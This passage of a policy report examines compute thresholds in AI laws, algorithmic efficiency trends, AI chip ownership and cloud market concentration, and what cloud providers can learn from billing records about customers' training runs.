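He also now thinks that Anthropic trained at 16 bits, where he had assumed 8, and that its chips run at a lower share of their peak speed than he had thought. Both his old and new estimates fit what he knew about the company's profit margins. California's threshold lies between the two estimates, so an outsider using public information could not have told whether these models were above it. Someone with the machines' records could make a better estimate, but Heim and Koessler's point about outside checks depends on such a person existing and having a reason to look.

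Nesov notes that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models but not all, and that the largest, sold as Fable and Mythos, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. He guesses 3 × 10^26 for the first version of Fable. The evidence shows that a threshold of 10^26 is too high to catch every model that advances the frontier, but not that compute has stopped mattering for the largest models. McCandlish himself calls compute an important foundation for AI research.

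It also changes the size of cluster that officials need to worry about. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could train such a model in less than ten months, but is only about a tenth of the size that triggered a report under the cancelled executive order. BackslashN worries that international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters could fail because a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to train a dangerous model.

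### Sixfold a year

Hooker's examples and Anthropic's disclosure both reflect gains in algorithmic efficiency, as developers find ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. If these gains are fast, increasingly capable models will fall below any fixed threshold.

Measuring the gains is difficult because models from different years have usually taken different tests. Ho and colleagues dealt with this by giving every model a capability score and every benchmark a difficulty score on one scale. Their statistical model predicts a result roughly as follows:

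predicted score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the slope reflects how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared, as long as enough other models were tested on both. With capability on a single scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level fell about sixfold a year.

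The arithmetic for a threshold is simple. If a capability costs 10^26 FLOP today, then after *t* years it costs:

10^26 ÷ 6^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year. The requirement falls below 10^25 FLOP after log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. A developer that needs just over California's threshold to reach a capability in December 2026 could expect to reach it without triggering the EU's presumption by about March 2028.

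The sixfold figure is uncertain. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a much lower one from small experiments. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, that is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability would take more than three and a half years to fall tenfold.

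Scale may explain part of the gap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithms that help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, a design might be 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Patel and Han used a millionth of the compute in the EU's threshold and left out post-training, so their experiments could easily understate the gains at the frontier. But scale dependence also weakens the 15-month calculation, because developers reproduce a capability in smaller runs as the compute it needs falls, and the newest methods may help less in those runs.

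Other evidence suggests that a sixfold rate is now too low. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures on how well 13 of its models predict unseen computer code. The models' error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's curve combines the effects of larger runs and better methods, so it doesn't directly give an efficiency rate. Still, Ho and colleagues made their estimate before the acceleration began.

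Nesov's guesses about Anthropic give a rough example from 2026. He thinks methods that became available after the company pre-trained the first Fable cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. If that model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer using the new methods could match it with 10^26, which is exactly California's threshold. Fifteen months is therefore best treated as the middle of a wide range, perhaps from less than a year to three or four years, and even the upper end is a short time for a number in a statute.

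### Reinforcement learning, inference and reuse

The total number of training operations also doesn't show how a developer used them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. For scale, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months after o3, scored only about five points higher than o3 on Epoch AI's index, which is probably the source of these scores.

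The laws count reinforcement learning (presumably, in the EU's case), but they give every operation equal weight, even though some may have much larger effects than others. A developer could use another 10^24 operations for more pre-training, where they might make little difference, or for reinforcement learning on a skill such as hacking, where they might make a large one, and the total would be the same. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. It notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reinforcement learning and of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

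Those long answers create a further problem because they use compute after training has finished. A model can often do better if it writes out more steps, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Ansari points out that the EU act and the old executive order impose no duties based on this kind of inference. California and New York don't count what customers do with a finished model either. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model makes heavy use of inference. The real trade-off between training and inference surely varies by task.

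The amounts involved are tiny compared with training. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Suppose someone has a model with 100 billion active parameters attempt a hard problem 1,000 times, writing 100,000 tokens each time:

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 2 × 10^19 FLOP

That is one part in 500,000 of the EU's threshold. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 14 hours, and somewhat longer in practice, since chips tend to be less efficient at generating text than at training. Adding up all of a model's inference wouldn't help a regulator much either, because the largest totals would belong to the most popular chatbots, where most of the computation goes to tasks like homework and emails.

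Extra inference has limits, however, because a thousand attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the one that worked. That is easy with a mathematical proof or a break-in to a computer, but hard with a business plan. Models trained with more compute can also use extra inference, so training compute may still rank models in roughly the right order even when every model can do more than its training total would suggest. That would be enough for a filter meant to find the strongest few models, but not for a threshold meant to mark the point where a particular danger begins, because that point moves whenever users find a better way to run the model.

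Developers can also transfer capability from one model to another through distillation, or build on models that others have published. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos that lists such reuse, along with fine-tuning and heavy inference, among the ways a capable model can fall below a threshold. Most developers do these things to save money and time, not to avoid the law, so some capable models would still fall below the threshold even if every company were honest.

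When a small model is distilled from a larger one, the EU does not count the larger model's compute. This misses cases in which the small model learned a great deal from the larger one. But including that compute would produce odd results. A small company that trained a modest model on text from a frontier model would have to count all of the frontier model's compute, however little its own model had learned. Someone would have to test the small model to know how much it had learned.

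### Moving the threshold

Defenders of thresholds can answer these criticisms by changing the number. Heim and Koessler recommend updating it, and the EU and California already have procedures for revising theirs. Hooker would have the threshold adjust automatically each year to always cover the top percentile of new models.

Which way the threshold should move depends on its purpose. If it is meant to watch the few companies at the frontier, it has to rise as training runs grow, or it will cover more and more companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. But catching every model with some dangerous ability requires lowering the threshold, because developers can reach that ability with less compute each year. Much of the disagreement over Anthropic's draft bill comes from trying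 to serve both purposes with a single number. David Sacks wants to regulate whoever is at the frontier, which he puts at 10^27 FLOP, while McCandlish wants to include models that are dangerous despite modest training runs.

Anthropic's disclosure weakens Sacks's position. If most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, a threshold near his figure would miss models that are clearly at the frontier. McCandlish also defended 10^25, which Anthropic had not done in its October replies. He expects the lower threshold to affect his own company more than most others, because he thinks its training is more efficient, and he considers that effect reasonable.

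Lowering the threshold works for a while but then becomes expensive. The table tracks a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training compute in December 2026, using the sixfold estimate and a constant rental price of $2.50 per H100-hour.

| Date | Compute for the same capability | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | $174 million |
| December 2027 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $29 million |
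| December 2028 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $5 million |
| December 2029 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | $800,000 |

By the last row, a threshold lowered to keep covering the same capability would apply to university departments and fairly small start-ups. There is some logic in covering them, since they could develop the dangerous capability. But the threshold would no longer exempt small developers, which was one of the main reasons for basing it on compute, and officials would have to find a few worrying models among many harmless ones. Sacks's worry about start-ups has less force if Anthropic's proposal is confined to large developers, as McCandlish describes it.

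The burden on a developer also depends on what it has to do once it crosses the threshold. A two-page notification at 10^25 would be a small burden for a company that has just spent $17 million on chips, but independent testing throughout training would be a significant one. California may be moving towards requiring such testing. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for binding safety standards, outside testing at every stage of a model's development, and emergency powers, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If these become law, the choice of threshold will matter much more than it does under the present disclosure rules.

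On this evidence, it would be better to set a low threshold that triggers light duties, then use tests to decide which models face heavy ones. Heim and Koessler originally proposed something close to this. This approach doesn't assume that 10^26, or any other figure, separates safe models from dangerous ones, but it would still need revising every year or two. California and New York currently have a high threshold and no way to cover models below it, and Anthropic's disclosure undermines that part of their design most.

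### Capability and control

Even with a perfect measure of capability, a regulator would still have to decide which company to give orders to. California's November recommendations include a power for the state to order the immediate shutdown of an AI model in an emergency. Suppose an official with that power learns that a training run has passed 10^26 operations and is producing something dangerous. If Google is training the model in its own data centre, the order goes to Google, but if Anthropic is training it at Colossus 1, the order could go to Anthropic or perhaps to xAI.

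Training compute totals 10^26 operations in both cases. That figure measures the amount of computation and doesn't identify who could interrupt it. A better benchmark or a lower threshold wouldn't identify the company that could cut the power or suspend the account either. To find that company, the official has to start from the chips.

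## Who owns the chips, and does a concentrated cloud market help or hinder control?

Five companies, known as hyperscalers, own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share comes from TPUs, chips it designs itself.

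With chip ownership this concentrated, regulators might easily control AI training by supervising a handful of owners and having them supervise everyone else. This would work only if the owners were willing to stop the people who use their chips, but several owners train frontier models themselves or hold large stakes in companies that do.

### Counting other people's chips

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from financial data. It divides chip makers' revenue by average prices to get a rough number of chips sold. Nvidia tells investors that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate how that half is split. Epoch AI attributes 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre sales to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 or 8% to Oracle. It checks these shares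 against what the companies spent on equipment. It attributes all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, which designs them.

Hyperscalers pay less per chip than other buyers, so a share of revenue understates their share of chips. Epoch AI corrects for this with a small formula:

chips per dollar, compared with the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10%, they get 3 to 6% more chips for their money. The last step converts every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak 8-bit speed with an H100's. Google's TPUv7 therefore counts as about 2.3 H100s, regardless of how fast it is in real training.

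Epoch AI uses the word "ownership" loosely. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer AI data centre, and Microsoft rents some chips from smaller clouds and then rents them out again. Epoch AI also counts chips when the maker records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. The 71% figure is a fair indication of who has the chips, but an official couldn't rely on it to identify which companies to contact.

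CoreWeave is the largest chip owner outside the big five for which there is a good estimate. It is a "neocloud", a newer cloud company that mostly rents out AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 811,000 to 866,000. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. Nobody outside the industry has a good breakdown of what the dozens of other neoclouds own, including Lambda, Nebius and Nscale.

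### Who uses the chips

The companies that own the most chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mostly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
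| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mostly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million were operating worldwide, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips, so the three companies' share was between 20% and 30%. The rest of the world's AI compute is used for tasks such as choosing advertisements, running free models and serving smaller companies.

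OpenAI's figure is the most reliable of the five because the company disclosed the electrical capacity it uses, 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI got almost the same answer, 1.64 million, when it started instead from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. Anthropic's figure is less reliable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that it rests mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to understate a competitor's capacity. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company says how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and other uses.

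OpenAI's total leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which could increase the total by as much as a quarter. OpenAI used to receive a fifth of the revenue from those sales, but since a renegotiation in April 2026 it has received none.

OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI admits this projection is naive, but even half of that growth would make a cloud provider very reluctant to lose these two customers.

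### Colossus 1

In May 2026, Anthropic signed a deal with SpaceX for Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX had bought the site's owner, xAI, in February. Elon Musk, who controls both companies, had mocked Anthropic as "Misanthropic". Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

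Accounts differ on why SpaceX rented a whole data centre, Colossus 1, to its rival Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when connecting the site to its other data centres. Musk said his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. SpaceX told investors it wanted to "monetize unused compute capacity" and expected to sign more such contracts, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX has since rented capacity to Google as well.

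The $1.25 billion a month also covers part of Colossus 2. If it covered only Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, more than double an ordinary rent of about $2.50. The true price must be lower, though Epoch AI suspects Anthropic is paying a large premium. A company doesn't usually pay a competitor above the market rate if it can get the same chips elsewhere.

Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on Google's TPUs, as well as on Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia chips. Google sells Gemini in direct competition with Claude, so this is a better example of a developer training on a rival's hardware than Colossus 1. Anthropic said the Colossus 1 capacity would go to Claude subscribers, which is inference rather than training.

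The Colossus deal still matters for training, because chips are interchangeable up to a point. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Serving subscribers from Colossus 1 in Memphis frees capacity elsewhere for research. If an official ordered SpaceX to shut down Colossus 1 to stop a dangerous Anthropic training run, Claude's subscribers would lose service while the run continued at an Amazon site in Indiana. Anthropic might later take chips off the run to get its subscribers back, but that would be its own decision.

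SpaceX can end the arrangement without being ordered to. According to its share prospectus, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic has since contracted for much more capacity, worth as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Those contracts have fixed periods that end in January and March 2027, after which the 90-day notice term applies again. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended*, a financial newsletter, that the first contract could end by early April, before much of the capacity meant to replace it arrives.

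### What competition authorities have found

Competition authorities have worried about concentration in cloud computing for years, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a long investigation in July 2025, which DCD reported under the headline *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*. The CMA put Amazon's and Microsoft's shares of British spending on rented infrastructure at 30 to 40% each, and found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. It wanted further investigations of both companies under newer powers, which let it give a firm "strategic market status" and then set rules for that firm's conduct.

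Fifteen months later, Amazon and Microsoft had cut the fees they charge customers to switch providers, but the CMA thought both must do more, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) adds that the remaining barriers affect customers who want to use several clouds at once, as well as those who want to leave one. On the same day, the CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in business software, not cloud (*Proposed decision*, 2026). The grounds still include barriers to switching, according to Ingham (2026) in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*. The consultation has closed.

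The European Commission opened three investigations of its own in November 2025. In two of them, it is examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts extra duties on very large platforms. It aimed to finish those two in about a year. In the third, it is examining whether the law, which legislators wrote mostly with app stores and search engines in mind, suits cloud computing.

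The work closest to AI came from the US Federal Trade Commission, whose staff reported in January 2025 on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received a share of the developers' revenue or equity, and in some cases rights to be consulted. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud. The staff worried that the partnerships would make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and would give the cloud companies sensitive technical information. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

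The CMA's market shares are a poor guide to who owns AI chips because they cover all rented cloud infrastructure, including storage and ordinary web servers. Google is a distant third in British cloud spending but owns more AI compute than Amazon or Microsoft. Meta owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute and has no cloud business. CoreWeave would hardly show up in the CMA's figures, yet it is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips. A regulator that chose which firms to supervise by cloud market share would leave out two of the seven biggest owners of AI chips, and probably a third, SpaceX.

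### Why a few large providers might help

Seven companies own nearly four fifths of the world's AI compute: the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX. Supervising a few firms is easier than supervising hundreds, and an agency with a few dozen staff could know all seven well.

Large providers also have lawyers, security teams and billing systems already, so a new duty to check customers would build on what they have. Evidence from chip smuggling also favors large providers, though weakly. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, mostly through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. But Epoch assumes that none of the chips attributed to hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI were diverted, so its estimate can't show that large companies are more careful.

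The most important argument is that a developer refused by a big provider would struggle to find enough chips elsewhere. The seven largest owners leave more than four million H100-equivalents to everyone else, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs only 100,000 of them for a month. But those four million chips are scattered among many sites and countries, some are in China, and most already have users. Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose about 30% in 2026 because supply was so tight. Even Anthropic, with billions of dollars to spend, ended up renting from Elon Musk. A developer with less money and a reputation for dangerous training runs would find it harder to rent chips.

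However, this advantage depends on the shortage. If the data centres now under construction open on time, or demand falls, a developer that one provider has refused will find others eager to rent out their unused machines.

### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, show how closely a developer can be tied to its cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute, own shares in it, compete with it and buy its models. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes Anthropic's warning that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete.

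Anthropic owes Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Amazon has also offered Anthropic up to $15 billion in further financing, in steps of $5 billion that Anthropic unlocks as it reaches targets for compute capacity. Google has offered up to $20 billion, subject to revenue targets and conditions in other compute contracts. Broadcom, which helps design and supply Google's TPUs, leases equipment to Anthropic and will lend it up to $42 billion to pay the rent, at 9% interest that accrues instead of being paid in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Zinner notes that Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each company can waive its own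 cap.

Would Amazon cut off Anthropic if it found a dangerous training run? Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, set each supplier's contract with Anthropic against that supplier's yearly revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 4.1% |
| Akamai, Broadcom | about 39% each |
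| SpaceX | 63% |
| Nscale | about 2,300% |

Losing Anthropic as a customer would have little effect on Amazon. It would destroy the business plan of Nscale, a small neocloud whose contract with Anthropic is worth about 23 times its present revenue. On revenue alone, concentration helps control, because only very large providers can afford to refuse a very large customer. If the market were split among twenty companies like Nscale, a regulator would have to rely on providers that couldn't refuse such a customer and stay in business.

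Amazon values its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon over ten years. If news of a suspended training run took 10% off Anthropic's value, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper, more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments. An Amazon employee who spotted something worrying in Anthropic's account would have to report it to managers who knew Amazon could lose that much.

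Google has the same conflict, and it also competes with Anthropic because it trains Gemini. If Google suspended a Claude training run on safety grounds, outsiders would have trouble telling a sincere decision from an attack on a competitor, even if the decision was right, and Anthropic's lawyers would certainly raise the question. Google's own lawyers would anticipate this, so Google would more likely do nothing unless a law required it to act.

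### Private power over who may train

Musk has been unusually open about how he decides who gets compute. In posts that Willison reproduces, he wrote that he was happy to lease Colossus 1 to Anthropic after spending a lot of time with its senior staff and being impressed by what they do to ensure that Claude is good for humanity. He promised compute to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity", and said SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" depending on what a customer's AI does.

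Musk published no standard for his test, and a developer that fails it has nobody to appeal to. He also competes with Anthropic, his customer. He had attacked the company in public before he changed his mind, and he could change it again. Some people will still find it reassuring that a chip owner at least asks what a customer is building. A hyperscaler's managers would have much the same power to refuse a customer, and the fewer providers there are, the more a refusal by one of them works like a ban.

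Providers also influence customers without refusing them service. In a November 2026 note, the industry analyst Nick Patience argues that Anthropic protects itself by spreading its compute over several suppliers, but that the hyperscalers own most of the capacity and so strongly influence Anthropic's costs and the prices everyone pays to build on Claude. A regulator that relied on those same companies to police AI training would add to a power that competition authorities are trying to reduce.

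### Three ways to train a model

How much a concentrated cloud market helps a regulator control AI development depends on the developer's arrangements. Suppose a training run on 100,000 H100s will reach 10^26 FLOP after 29 days, and on day ten an official decides it is too dangerous to continue.

If the developer rents everything from one hyperscaler, the official has to contact only that company. It can stop the whole run, and its billing records cover every chip-hour. The developer then has to find another 100,000 chips in a tight market, which would probably take months. OpenAI was in roughly this position for the several years when Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft was also its largest outside investor, so it had a strong reason not to intervene voluntarily, but a legal order would have forced it to.

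Anthropic, for example, uses several providers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, most or all of them for Anthropic. If Amazon had shut it out of that campus, Anthropic would still have had around 720,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere, seven times what this run needs. Moving a run from Trainium chips to TPUs or Nvidia chips takes work because each kind needs different software. Anthropic has spent years on that problem, and Forlini describes a system Anthropic built to place each job on whichever company's chips suit it best. A refusal by one provider would delay the run somewhat but not stop it.

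An official with power over all the providers could still stop the run, since only about half a dozen of them matter. But the official would have to reach them together, and no single provider's records would show the whole run, so it might be simpler to send the order to Anthropic.

If Google trains the model on its own chips, there is no outside provider. The official can give Google an order, and Google presumably obeys the law, but nobody outside the company has separate usage records to check its total. Nobody outside can stop the run either, except the electricity company, which could take the crude step of turning off the power. Even the chip seller has less influence than usual, because Google designs the chips that supply three quarters of its compute.

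Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI mostly use chips that belong to their own corporate group, and together they accounted for a little over half of the compute in Epoch AI's table. A scheme that relied on cloud providers to watch their customers would therefore miss about half of the compute that the five leading developers use. Amazon and Microsoft also have teams that build large models, so Oracle is the only one of the five hyperscalers whose main role is to rent computing power to others.

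Concentration in the cloud market gives regulators leverage over developers that rent their chips, especially those that rely on a single provider with no stake in their success. It gives regulators no such leverage over companies that train models on their own chips. A market of ten mid-sized providers that only rent out chips would be harder to supervise than one of five hyperscalers, but more developers would depend on an outside company for their hardware.

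Anthropic is also setting up data centres that depend less on cloud companies. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will lease the sites and equipment from partners that secure the land and power and manage the buildings, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Those partners could presumably switch the machines off, but under this arrangement they would probably learn much less than a cloud provider would about what Anthropic runs on them.

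### Would compliance costs drive out small clouds?

Requiring cloud companies to check their customers imposes a fixed cost, which takes a larger share of revenue at small firms. A company with 1,000 H100s, rented 80% of the time at $2.50 an hour, earns about $17.5 million a year in revenue. A $2 million compliance team would take 11% of that. The same team would take 0.04% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue of $5.1 billion. Some small providers would sell their businesses or drop the customers who need the most checking, and the hyperscalers would take on those customers.

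Regulators could exempt the smallest clouds at little risk. A cloud with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak would take 290 days to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP and about eight years to complete one of 10^26. A developer might combine ten exempt providers, but it would need fast connections between them, a lot of time, and for none of the providers to notice that one customer had booked all their machines. Basing the exemption on the size of the order instead of the size of the provider would better close that gap.

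For neoclouds big enough to host frontier training, debt is a much bigger worry than compliance. Patience reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield around 15% and that Nvidia has become choosier about which neoclouds it supports. Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda after Lambda missed a deadline, and up to $44.6 billion of Anthropic's business with Nscale depends on financing that no one has yet secured. If the market concentrates further in 2027, lenders will probably have contributed more to it than any customer-verification rule.

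### Easier switching

Competition authorities want customers to be able to leave their cloud provider, while a regulator that relies on a provider's refusal to serve a developer would rather they couldn't. In practice, these aims conflict less than they seem to. The CMA could abolish the fees for moving data out of a cloud, which authorities have attacked, without making a frontier developer any harder to supervise, because the fees hardly matter to a company of that kind. A trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up two terabytes, so moving its weights costs $180 at a typical list price of nine cents a gigabyte. The full saved state of a half-finished training run might be eight times bigger and cost about $1,400 to move, compared with $174 million in chip rental for the run.

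Such a developer is tied to its provider by a lack of available chips elsewhere, software written for one kind of chip, and minimum commitments. Zinner reports that Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't put it right. A remedy that limited those commitments, or made training software work on any chip, would let smaller developers spread their work across providers as Anthropic does. A provider's refusal to serve a developer would then have less effect, which would protect developers from arbitrary decisions but weaken a control that officials might rely on.

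Computer Weekly's *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance*, an opinion article, asks the CMA for enforceable commitments because big technology companies often find ways around regulators' directives. Safety requirements need to be enforceable too. A government that wants to stop a dangerous training run can order every provider in its jurisdiction to refuse service to the developer, and the order works however easy it is to switch providers. But the government needs to know which developer to name, and providers can help with that only if they can tell what their customers are doing.

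## What can a cloud provider know about a customer's training run?

A cloud provider can usually tell who is paying for its chips, how many the customer has and for how long. With some effort, it can also make a good guess about whether the chips are training a model. It normally can't see which model is being trained, on what data or for what purpose, because cloud contracts restrict its access to customers' code and files.

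### Four jobs for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers do four jobs for AI regulators: secure the systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce the rules. These jobs require very different amounts of information about the customer.

A provider can help protect a developer's weights from theft mostly by watching its own buildings, staff and networks, without knowing what the customer is training. Heim and colleagues think that a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group.

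Record keeping doesn't require the provider to collect new information either. The provider stores the data it already collects for billing and maintenance, and an investigator can use those records after an accident to find out which customer had the chips.

Verification takes much more, because the provider has to establish who the customer is, what kind of work is running and how much computation it uses. Heim and colleagues judged all three feasible for very large jobs. A regulator might also want to know whether a developer trained on biological data or ran a particular safety test, but Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider can't check such details today without reading the customer's code and data.

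Enforcement can require little information about the customer's work. To suspend an account, the provider needs the account number and a reason, which can come from outside, for example from the police. Stopping one dangerous model while the customer's other work continues is harder, because the provider would have to know which jobs involve that model.

### What the provider's records show

When a company opens an account, the provider collects names, a billing address, bank details and tax numbers. It later logs the internet addresses and devices from which the company's staff sign in. These records normally identify the legal entity that pays and suggest where its staff work, but a customer can fake many of them or sign up through a shell company that has a real bank account and address.

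Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest two further checks, mainly for chip exporters. One traces a buyer's owners through corporate filings. The other compares the buyer's stated use with its line of business, which would flag a biology laboratory with unusually high compute use. They rate the ownership check as moderately effective and the business check as weak, since a determined buyer can acquire a front company whose business fits the order. Neither check matters much for the biggest customers, because the provider already knows who they are, as Amazon does with Anthropic.

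Providers charge by the chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. Heim and colleagues consider billing records very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers convert the billed chip-hours into operations using the same hardware formula as developers, and assume a standard share of peak speed when the actual share has not been measured.

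Suppose a customer's bill shows 24,000 H100s for 90 days. That is 51.8 million chip-hours, or about $130 million at $2.50 an hour. If the chips ran at their full 16-bit speed throughout, they performed:

51.8 million × 3,600 seconds × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

Training usually runs at 30 to 50% of the chips' peak speed and can use 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so the same cloud bill could correspond to a wide range of total training compute.

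| Share of peak speed | At 16 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100% | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

At realistic speeds, this customer's training run would be below California's threshold of 10^26 operations if it used 16-bit numbers and above it if it used 8-bit numbers. The provider can't tell from the bill which format the customer used. Every figure in the table also assumes that the chips spent the whole 90 days on a single training run. If the customer used half of them to answer users' questions, the training total would be half as large.

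The bottom right figure is an upper bound, so it is mainly useful for ruling out customers. Even at full 8-bit speed, H100s need about 14 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, which costs about $35 million. A provider can safely ignore any customer who has spent less than that, unless the customer is also renting elsewhere. Reaching the EU's threshold takes 1.4 million chip-hours, which costs $3.5 million.

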